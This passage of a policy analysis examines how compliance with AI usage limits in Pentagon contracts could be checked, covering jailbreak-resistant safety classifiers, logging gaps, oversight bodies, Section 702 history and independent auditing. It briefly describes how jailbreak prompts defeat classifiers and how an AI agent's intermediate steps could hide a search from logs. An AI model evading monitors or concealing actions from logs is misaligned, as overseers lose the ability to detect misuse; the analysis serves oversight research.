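Anthropic's researchers have published figures for classifiers that guard Claude against requests for help with chemical and similar weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 10,000 machine-written "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into answering. The classifiers cut the success rate of these prompts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, and raised refusals on ordinary customer traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version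 had a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on customer traffic.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, the illustrative month would produce about 500 false alarms, and around 15 per cent of flags would be real. That would be a great improvement, but there is little reason to expect such a low rate on a military network. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, whereas a request to trace a phone may be lawful or not depending on who owns the phone and why it is being traced. Military users also write routinely about targets, explosives and people's movements, which ordinary customers rarely mention.

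The sensitivity figure applies even less well to a surveillance limit, because Sharma and colleagues knew that every test prompt was an attack. To measure sensitivity for such a limit, a provider would need military requests that lawyers had already judged to be prohibited.

OpenAI's February announcement and July principles both mention classifiers without giving an error rate. To estimate the error rate on the Department's network, reviewers would have to judge a sample of real requests by hand, including some the classifiers let through.

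### Staff inside the Department

OpenAI's security-cleared staff could supply some of the context that a classifier lacks. The company says that engineers help the government use the system and that safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". The contract amendment of 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, provides for the engineers. They may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations.

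An engineer in such a post could learn which databases an office had connected to the model, which tasks it had automated and which of the model's refusals annoyed its staff. If the office wanted help feeding purchased location data to the model, the engineer might know about it before any request reached a classifier. The 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI also allowed the companies to receive briefings on the Department's missions.

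But the engineer sees only the work the Department grants access to, and cannot lawfully share classified details with colleagues who lack clearance. Those colleagues may include the executives who would decide how to respond to a breach. The engineer is also there to make the system useful to the Department, which makes it awkward to report on the Department.

The researchers' role is less clear. "In the loop" could mean that they approve sensitive uses, read some of the logs or advise on the next update. OpenAI does not specify in its announcement which of these they do, or whether they can stop anything.

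Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that such close integration "casts some doubt" on the contractual limits. She may be right that integration makes a company less willing to object, but it could also make some breaches harder to hide from the company.

### Deployment through another contractor

A provider learns less when its model reaches users through another company's product. Claude, for example, ran on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to Tillipman. The Washington Post reported that Claude was generating proposed targets there in the Iran campaign.

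On a platform of this kind, an analyst may never write to the model. The analyst might select an area on a map and press a button. The platform's software would then collect records about the area, insert them into a prepared prompt and send it to the model. The analyst might get back a list of sites. If the provider could read the request at all, it would see the contractor's account and wording. It might not learn who the analyst was, what the mission was or what anyone did with the list.

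The provider's legal rights may also change when the government uses its model through a contractor. Tillipman explains that a separate commercial agreement between the provider and the contractor may govern that use, with different rights and remedies. OpenAI's right to run classifiers under its own Pentagon agreement would not automatically extend to an OpenAI model inside another company's platform. OpenAI's announcement does not mention that situation.

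Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He did not know, according to The Intercept. His answer suggests that a provider may learn little about even a widely reported strike, but it is not evidence that Claude played a part.

Hundreds of Google employees raised the same worry in April, when they asked their chief executive to refuse classified work and warned that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge, the Los Angeles Times reported. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs went further and told ClearanceJobs that Google "has no visibility into how the AI is deployed". His claim is plausible, but he appears to base it on the reported contract terms, not on knowledge of the network.

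### When the safety stack blocks a lawful request

OpenAI's published wording doesn't settle whether the safety stack or the "all lawful purposes" clause prevails when the stack blocks something that Department lawyers have approved.

If the stack takes precedence over the clause, OpenAI can block a lawful use, which is close to the "veto power" that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. If the clause takes precedence, the Department can insist that the request go through, and OpenAI loses its means of enforcement. The two sides could negotiate each case, but a commander in the middle of an operation may not have time.

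Altman has suggested that the stack would prevail. He told employees that the government would not force OpenAI to override a model that refused a task, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Secures Deal to Deploy AI Models on Pentagon’s Classified Networks*. This is a second-hand report of a staff meeting and does not reveal the contract's wording. Tillipman recounts that at a meeting in March, Altman said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". She concludes that the government tolerates the stack but has not bound itself to accept it.

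The Department's statements support her, including Hegseth's January memo against usage constraints. Michael told CNBC in May that guardrails were "negotiable" with each company and had to fit the government's values and restrictions, the Los Angeles Times reported. The disputed document, which includes a request for "minimal refusal rates", also supports her. Biddle found that OpenAI and the government signed a paper on 6 February accepting a contract version numbered P00003, the same number as the disputed document, though OpenAI maintains that it rejected the phrase.

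The D.C. Circuit's ruling worsens the conflict for every provider, because the majority counted a refusal by Claude against Anthropic. A provider whose stack blocked lawful military requests might be treated the same way, even if its contract allowed the block.

The parties could reduce the conflict by letting the stack record suspicious requests without blocking them. The commander could then proceed, and the evidence would remain available for later review. But OpenAI would lose the ability to stop a prohibited use as it happens, which Tillipman considers the main advantage of technical controls over contract terms.

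A provider under pressure may also loosen the classifier, which would make its flags weaker evidence. If flags fell from 5,000 a month to 500, the cause might be better behaviour or a higher threshold, and a checker could not tell which without a dated history of the classifier's settings.

### Independent of the customer

When OpenAI says it can verify its limits "independently", it means it does not have to take the Department's word. But OpenAI is still a party to the contract. It sells the model, sets the classifier's threshold and decides what to tell the public.

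A provider that found a breach would have strong commercial reasons to handle it quietly. OpenAI could lose its Pentagon contract and later government work in a public quarrel, as Anthropic's exclusion showed. Competitors add to the pressure, and Altman predicted that at least one rival, probably xAI, would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

OpenAI also has customers who care about the limits. In the days after it announced the agreement, people uninstalled ChatGPT at a rate nearly 300 per cent higher than before, according to Glover. That gives the company a reason to prevent breaches, but also a reason not to publicise any it fails to prevent. On a classified network, it might not be free to disclose a breach even if it wanted to.

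OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract. Tillipman objects that the prohibited use would already have happened by then. The government also might not let the provider leave. She cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until there was a replacement.

Amodei called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. His company competes with OpenAI and had lost the same customer, so his judgment should carry somewhat less weight.

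Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, made a more general objection, telling The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She was discussing forecasts of what AI might do, but the conflict is at least as strong when a company reports on whether its largest customers have kept their promises. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* likewise warns that industry leaders are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of technologies in which they have a financial stake. A report from OpenAI that found no breach would therefore carry less weight than the same report from someone with no stake in the result, though none of this is evidence that OpenAI would conceal a breach.

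In another setting, OpenAI backed a requirement for annual independent audits in an October letter to California's governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

By July OpenAI was also describing its role more modestly. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies the company's principles to its existing Pentagon work. In those principles, OpenAI says it "is not the right institution to oversee government use of AI". It accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments, and it treats logs and classifiers as a supplement to oversight by government officials. This is easier to believe than the February claim, which is still on OpenAI's website. OpenAI also says it should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate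 body can meaningfully oversee their use. By that standard, whether it should be on the classified networks at all depends on how well the government can check itself.

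## What the buyer and the government's own watchdogs can check

The Department of Defense holds records that a provider lacks. Its staff know which databases an office has connected to a model, who ordered a search and which lawyer approved it. But the usage limits in these contracts mostly restrict the Department itself, so a Department official who checks compliance is reviewing the work of colleagues. How far a finding of no violations can be trusted depends on what that official is allowed to see and on who can overrule or dismiss them.

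### Inside the Department

The contracting officer signs the agreement for the government, is responsible for making sure the vendor delivers what the government pays for, and can hold the vendor to the contract. The officer sees the full agreement, the invoices and the vendor's reports, but normally learns how staff use the product from the office that uses it. An officer who suspected the government of a breach would therefore probably have to get the evidence from the people under suspicion.

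*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on Hegseth's January memo, argues that "any lawful use" language shifts risk management to the government just as retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking its acquisition workforce. The memo treats testing and contracting procedures as "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board may waive. It also makes "model objectivity" a main criterion for purchases but gives contracting officers no method for judging it.

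The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) knows the technology better. It awarded the 2025 prototype agreements, and since August 2025 it has reported to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Any assessment it made of a vendor's model would therefore go to the official who negotiated with the vendors.

In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy, Congress gave the CDAO more responsibility for checking AI. The office must lead a team that writes a standard way of assessing the Department's AI models, covering performance, testing, security and "compliance with ethical principles" (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The team must also set up a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI. An auditor could compare the list of approved uses with the logs and ask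 about any use that appeared only in the logs.

The framework is not due until June 2027, and the Department has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the Department use it in a year. If 40 analysts ran their own model on location data, it would not count, although it might do more harm than a system that thousands of people use to draft emails. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems could be available to only a few users, and suggest that Congress ask how the Department will assess them.

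The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an office that Congress created in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The director answers to the Secretary but also sends Congress an annual report, and the office can see test plans and results that the armed services would sometimes prefer to keep private. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It would be a good place to find out whether the "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in OpenAI's weapons clause had taken place.

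In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Department said that the office duplicated other work and that the cuts would save about $300 million a year. Some duplication is plausible because each service runs its own tests, but those testers belong to the service that wants the system. Gledhill warned the same year, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, that lawmakers were also rolling back testing requirements. Even at full strength, the office would not have checked whether an analyst later used a model to follow an American, because its tests cover how well the model performs.

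The Department's Inspector General is better placed to investigate use. The office can demand documents, interview staff and take complaints from whistleblowers, and it reports to both the Secretary and Congress. However, the Secretary can legally stop an audit or investigation that involves intelligence, operational plans or certain other sensitive matters if he decides that national security requires it. Congress must then be notified. Most uses covered by the red lines would fall within those categories.

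The president can also remove an inspector general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others. In September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate anyone.

The office still criticised Hegseth in a December 2025 report for sharing details of a coming strike in Yemen on the messaging app Signal. Hegseth declined an interview. The Department could supply only part of the message thread, so the investigators relied on the copy that The Atlantic had published. If logs from a classified AI system were missing, an investigator would be unlikely to find a published copy.

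The Inspector General's earliest known work on AI was a 2020 audit, which found that Department organisations were not consistently applying security controls to their AI data and technology. The audit did not test whether they followed limits on how AI may be used.

### Outside the Department

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Hegseth cannot dismiss GAO's head or order it to drop an audit. GAO has a legal right to agency records and can sue an agency that withholds them, but not if the records concern activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. This exception weakens GAO's power to obtain the records it would most need to audit a limit on surveillance.

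GAO usually begins work because a committee asks or a law requires it. In June 2023 it reported that the Department had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. GAO could also examine whether each of these agreements requires logs, whether anyone keeps them, and whether anyone has reviewed the flagged requests. Those findings would be valuable even if GAO never read any classified prompts.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, has more expertise in frontier models, the most capable ones. It tests these models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. CAISI answers to the commerce secretary and has no power to demand the Pentagon's records.

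CAISI also leads a task force, formed in November 2024, that includes specialists from the Defense and Energy departments and other agencies. The government already tests some models on classified systems. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, had tested Claude in a Top Secret environment to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. A similar test could show whether a version supplied to the Pentagon refuses fewer requests than the commercial one, but it would not show what people there had asked it to do.

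The armed services and intelligence committees in Congress can receive classified briefings, subpoena witnesses and withhold money. They can also change the rules, which the other oversight bodies cannot do. But they often know only what the Department tells them, and members cannot freely repeat classified information.

Congress has so far mostly asked for information. The fiscal 2026 law required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to write policy on advanced AI, with a report due by 31 January 2027. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the committee. Basumallik and colleagues found that, as of 30 June, no public document showed whether the Department had set up the committee by its April deadline. The law did not require the Department to announce the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether it missed the deadline.

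Rozenshtein argues in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) that Congress has imposed limited reporting duties but hasn't decided which uses of AI the military may pursue. He points out that a company's limits on use, unlike a statute, stop applying when the government buys from another supplier. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and have promised to examine Pentagon contracting closely.

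### The Section 702 record

The government's record of checking secret surveillance is better evidence than its plans for checking AI. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Messages that Americans send to those foreigners end up in the same databases. FBI staff can search these databases for a particular American's name or email address, which officials call a query.

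The rules on queries resemble a usage limit in an AI contract. They restrict what staff may look for in data the government already holds, on systems outsiders can't see. Whether a query is proper often depends on why someone ran it. An FBI employee must generally have reason to expect that the query will return foreign intelligence or, in narrower circumstances, evidence of a crime.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence and lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division jointly review queries after they are run. For years they checked samples. They report violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and must approve the agencies' procedures each year. The reviewers work for the executive branch but not for the FBI, and the court is part of the judiciary.

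In an April 2022 opinion, the court described more than 278,000 improper queries, most of them from 2020 and early 2021. One analyst had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, but only eight had strong enough links to foreign influence to justify a search. Staff had also searched for 133 people arrested during the protests of summer 2020. The government released the opinion in May 2023, so the public learned of the protest searches almost three years after they happened.

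By then the FBI had changed its search system. Starting in 2021, staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which the system had previously included by default, and a lawyer had to approve large batches of queries. In April 2024 Congress told the Justice Department to audit every query about an American, and required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each one in most cases.

FBI queries about Americans fell from nearly three million in the year to November 2021 to 5,518 in 2024, according to the intelligence director's annual reports. The first figure is somewhat misleading, because well over half of those queries came from one investigation into foreign hackers. But the count had already dropped to about 57,000 in 2023, so most of the fall since then had nothing to do with that case.

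FBI Director Kash Patel has told Congress that the bureau's queries are now "over 99 percent compliant", a figure he attributed to the FISA Court. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* disputes what the figure covers. It cites press reports of an undisclosed court ruling that criticised agencies for using filter tools to find Americans' communications without logging the searches as queries. An analyst could run a broad search, then narrow the results to messages involving one American. The article argues that such searches escaped both the audits and the annual count.

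The ruling is secret, so its details and the number of searches remain uncertain. If the account is right, Patel's figure could still be true of the logged queries. At the 2024 volume, 99 per cent compliance would mean about 55 improper queries. The figure would not show how many improper searches were made through the filter.

A language model could create the same gap. Suppose an AI agent reads 10,000 intercepted messages to answer a question about a foreign company, and sets aside 40 that mention a particular American. If the log records only what the analyst typed, it shows one search about a foreign company and no sign of the American. A checker would need to see the agent's intermediate steps as well as the prompt and the answer.

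The Section 702 record partly supports self-checking. Government lawyers found abuses that outsiders could not have found, and the FBI made fewer improper queries after the court objected. But those lawyers had a log to work from and a duty to report, and the court could refuse to approve the programme's procedures. Neither OpenAI's published contract wording nor Google's reported terms provide for any of this. Without such provisions, the Department's own reviewers could find a breach and have nobody outside the Department to report it to.

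Another outside check on Section 702 has weakened. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to classified information, published a report on the programme in 2023. A majority of its members recommended requiring court approval to search the programme's data for Americans. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members. That left one member, and the board needs three to vote on opening an investigation or issuing a report.

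Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but surveillance under it continues because existing court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* In April the House passed a renewal to 2029 that would have the intelligence director's office review every FBI search for an American each month, but the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up. Administration officials want Congress to renew the law before January because a Democratic Congress would probably demand stronger warrant requirements, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026).

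More than two dozen civil society groups want Congress to keep the renewal out of the defence bill and debate it separately. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, they argue that AI is making it cheaper to compile and analyse Americans' data. They also ask Congress to stop agencies from buying data that would otherwise require a warrant to collect. Banning those purchases would settle part of the dispute over "any lawful use", since the Department could no longer treat them as lawful.

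### What vendors must report

The Department's checks on itself are uneven, but it has been asking vendors for more information. In October it issued standard contract language to carry out Trump's executive order on "unbiased AI". The two principles in that language are "truth-seeking", which means a model should put accuracy first and admit uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality", which means it should not slant its answers towards a political position.

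MeriTalk reported that officials may ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report outputs that seem to break the principles. For riskier uses, they may also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and other safeguards. If the Department sends written notice of an apparent violation, the vendor has 15 business days to respond. The Department intends these to be material terms of the contract, which gives it grounds to act against a vendor that does not correct a problem.

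The order is mandatory, but each part of the Department may adapt the language to the purchase. Two offices buying the same model could therefore ask for different documents. Both would rely heavily on the vendor's description of its training and safeguards, although they could check some outputs themselves by rerunning the same prompt.

The process lets users report bad answers but doesn't address bad uses of the model. If a model gave an analyst a slanted summary of an election, the analyst could report it, and the vendor would have about three weeks to explain. But if the analyst asked the model to trace the people at a protest and it answered accurately, the output would satisfy both principles. The templates still show that the Department considers it practical to put documentation requirements, a complaint process and deadlines into an AI contract.

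A proposal from Banks and his fellow senator Kirsten Gillibrand would add regular reports on security. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules. Companies would then have to disclose:

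- who has access to a model's training and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves;
- security measures, suspected incidents and unauthorised access;
- cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted on its own without prompting.

Each company would certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. It would report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

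These deadlines start when the company discovers something, so a company that looks less carefully has less to report. Certification helps because an executive may be more careful before signing a statement that could later prove false. But for the Department to know whether the statement is true, someone would still have to inspect the access records or test the safeguards.

The threshold also needs a clear definition, because all four companies would meet it if it counted the $200 million ceilings of their 2025 awards, but fewer might if it counted actual payments.

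The bill is clearly useful for checking suppliers. Banks wants the Pentagon to detect insider threats, and Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". But the companies would report to the Pentagon, so a company could meet every deadline while the Pentagon used its model for mass surveillance.

### Rules for the Department's own use

Some existing and proposed duties cover the Department's own conduct, but they vary in how much they would reveal about a breach of a usage limit.

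| Duty | Status in late 2026 | Who supplies the information | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unbiased AI" documents and replies | Issued in October | Vendor | Model outputs |
| 90-day certification and incident reports | Proposed by Banks and Gillibrand | Vendor | Vendor security and model behaviour |
| Assessment of major AI systems | Law, due by January 2028 | Department | Models, with a process for approving uses |
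| Notice of autonomous weapons waivers | Law | Department | Exceptions to Directive 3000.09 |
| AI incident programme | In the House defence bill | Department | Incidents and vulnerabilities |
| Written approval, logs and notice to Congress | Proposed by Gillibrand | Department | High-consequence uses |

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it allows a waiver for urgent military need. The fiscal 2026 law already requires the Department to tell the defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver. The notice must be unclassified, but may have a classified annex, and must give the reason, the system and the expected duration.

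This gives Congress a dated record of a decision about the military's own use of autonomy. However, the law doesn't require a new notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected, a gap that Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to close. And a weapon that passes the normal review needs no waiver, even if a company would consider that weapon to have crossed its red line.

On 5 June Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. After an update, a checker would need to know whether OpenAI's contract still holds the Department to the 2023 version it cites.

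Gillibrand's separate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would go much further. The Department would need written approval before deploying AI for "high-consequence" purposes such as lethal targeting or analysis of individual Americans. The approving official would first have to ensure that the Department had tested the system, reviewed its legality and set up logs good enough for an investigation. The Secretary would normally have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment in each category.

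The approving official would need to be at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This would identify who made the decision, but an under secretary who had negotiated the contract, as Michael did, could also approve the use. The logs would be more useful for an outside check because they would give a later investigator evidence besides the official's own account.

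The bill would also bar the Department from using AI to track Americans located in the United States, map their contacts or assign them risk scores. Applied to the three analysts in the earlier example, its wording resolves some questions and leaves others open:

- The analyst who asks where a named American went in March would break the rule if that person was in the country, unless an exception applied.
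- The six Americans whose phones were near a building overseas would fall outside the rule while they remained abroad.
- The threat assessment for troops entering an American city would depend on an exception for force protection, which requires a "specific, credible, and articulable threat". A general search for possible troublemakers would not meet that test.

This rule lists particular acts, so a checker could apply it more easily than "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance". The drafting still needs work, because the printed text puts an exception for activity that federal law expressly authorises only in the last item, about selecting people for investigation, and lawyers could argue over whether it covers the other items. Gillibrand introduced the bill on 2 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee.

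The fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill is further along. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The bill would create a programme to track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Department, including those that arise when staff operate a system. Whether the programme would catch deliberate misuse depends on how the Department applies the definition of an incident. The Department might not count a prohibited search if the model worked correctly, though a file leaked by a model would plainly qualify.

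The House bill would also create a framework for deploying new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Faster deployment is compatible with incident reporting, but it would leave the Department less time to test each model before problems appeared in use.

The House version would give the Department a year to update its autonomous weapons policy and would require procedures to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force. The Senate committee's version prescribes the policy in more detail, but Basumallik and colleagues could not tell from it whether the Department could still grant waivers. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the committee also wants a department-wide system for deploying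 AI agents.

Banks's reporting plan may reach the defence bill in some form. In a Fox interview, *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, he discussed bipartisan legislation in the NDAA that would require AI contractors to report insider threats. Representative Ronny Jackson's House amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), would instead have the Secretary issue non-binding guidance on the same threats.

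The Senate failed to begin debate on its version in July, in a 50–46 vote. Democrats objected to the war in Iran and the level of spending. Negotiators were still working on a compromise text in late November, Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported, and some lawmakers wanted to attach the Section 702 renewal to it. Both chambers must approve the final text. Any bill, including either of Gillibrand's, lapses if it has not passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

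## Whether the checker must be independent, and who should choose and pay it

Between them, the Department and an AI provider could probably detect most breaches of a usage limit. Outsiders would still need a reason to believe them when they report that there were none. The argument for an independent audit starts from three premises:

1. The Department and the provider hold nearly all the evidence of how people use the model.
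2. Both may lose by disclosing a breach.
3. The people a breach would harm are not parties to the agreement.

Therefore, when the two parties agree that all is well, outsiders have learned little.

In most contracts, a breach harms one of the parties, who then has a reason to complain. A school that pays for a new roof will complain if the roof leaks. But if the Department breaks a limit on surveillance, it harms someone who never signed the contract and probably doesn't know about the search.

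How much outsiders learn from the parties reporting no breach depends on how often the parties would disclose one. To take invented figures, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a breach in a given year and expects the parties to disclose one breach in five. If the parties report no breach, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. If an auditor who would find and report four breaches in five reports none, it falls to about 2 per cent. The parties' own report would be as informative as the auditor's if they would also disclose four breaches in five.

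The parties hold most of the evidence, more so for surveillance than for weapons. An airstrike leaves ruins and witnesses, even if they can't show whether a model picked the target. When an analyst searches someone's location records, that person has nothing to show a reporter. Leaks sometimes provide the missing evidence, but nobody can rely on them, and a year without one is weak evidence that nobody broke the agreement.

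It is less certain that disclosure hurts both parties, because their interests sometimes conflict. For example, the government readily complained to the courts about refusals by Claude, its supplier's model. Checking by the two parties can therefore work reasonably well for the provider's failings, since the customer gains by exposing them. But the usage limits mostly restrict the customer, and a provider that exposed a breach would risk its contract. Anthropic accepted that kind of loss in 2026, but in a dispute over contract terms, not a breach.

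The people at risk are not parties to the agreements. Tillipman notes that the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes bind the government regardless of the contract, so Americans have some rights. But they can't assert those rights against a search they don't know about, and they usually couldn't enforce a contract limit stricter than the law. The argument is strong for limits on the Department's conduct and weaker for duties the provider owes the Department.

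### The case for leaving it to the two parties

*Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) describes the dispute as essentially a procurement disagreement, in which the military decides what to buy, companies decide what to sell and on what conditions, and either can walk away. Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some corporate funding. His description is a good starting point for the view that bargaining is enough, though he doesn't draw that conclusion himself.

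On that view, each side can hold the other to the deal because the Department will want next year's models and the company will want next year's contract. But the Department can choose among several companies, while a company that wants classified defence work has only one possible customer. The company may therefore overlook a breach to protect its future business.

Public pressure had the clearest effect in 2026. After OpenAI announced its agreement, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. OpenAI published its amendment within days. Tillipman attributes the change to this backlash rather than to any formal legal review. The timing and Altman's later admission that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy" support her explanation.

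The protesters were reacting to terms that OpenAI had published and to a public dispute, so they didn't need to see a log. They could protest against a breach only if they learned of it. Employees with security clearances might learn of one, but they could not lawfully tell the public what they had seen on a classified network.

A provider can also refuse to deal. Anthropic did so and never accepted the terms it objected to, although the Department then bought from its competitors. Refusal is harder once a contract is running. Tillipman explains that under an ordinary federal contract, a company in a dispute must normally keep working and claim compensation later. Under an Other Transaction agreement, its right to leave depends on what the parties negotiated. In either case, the provider has to know about a breach before it can leave because of one.

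Outside auditing is compatible with democratic control of defence. The most serious argument against it is that voters choose the president and Congress, who are responsible for defence, while nobody elects a private auditor. Castro is right that the Pentagon should keep "ultimate authority over lawful use", but an auditor who reports whether the Department kept a promise it chose to make takes no decision away from it. Thayer's complaint about a private veto applies to a company that could stop an operation, and an auditor who reads the logs months later can't do that. Elected officials also need this information to do their job, because neither Congress nor voters can respond to a breach they haven't heard about.

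The objection has merit where a term is vague. An auditor who decided that "intentionally" covers results an analyst could foresee would be making policy, which is a good reason to report such cases as undecided. Castro himself accepts auditing as one layer of oversight, alongside internal controls, technical safeguards and legal review.

### A randomised experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who hires the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

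Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study normally hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the regulator. The scheme's formal safeguards required auditors to get a new certificate every two years and barred them from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

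Plants that disclosed a price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The study covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system:

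- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- **Central payment.** A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
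- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the same colleges visited some of those plants too, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare both systems with independent readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but independent readings showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Suspiciously, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the independent ones. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

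The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Better auditors don't seem to explain the change, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones.

The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the comparison group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Part of the difference was due to a few extreme readings in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap them. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

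Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. So a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

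The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change helped on its own. The study also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

The clearest lesson for AI contracts is that certification, rotation and the threat of being struck off did not keep auditors honest when the plants they examined hired and paid them. AI contracts could also use back-checks, in which a second team re-examines 20 per cent of the requests that an auditor has cleared, provided the logs are complete.

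Paying for accuracy would be harder here because honest reviewers may disagree about whether an analyst meant to track an American, whereas honest engineers who measure the same smoke should get similar numbers. A bonus for agreeing with a second reviewer would reward the first for guessing what the second thinks.

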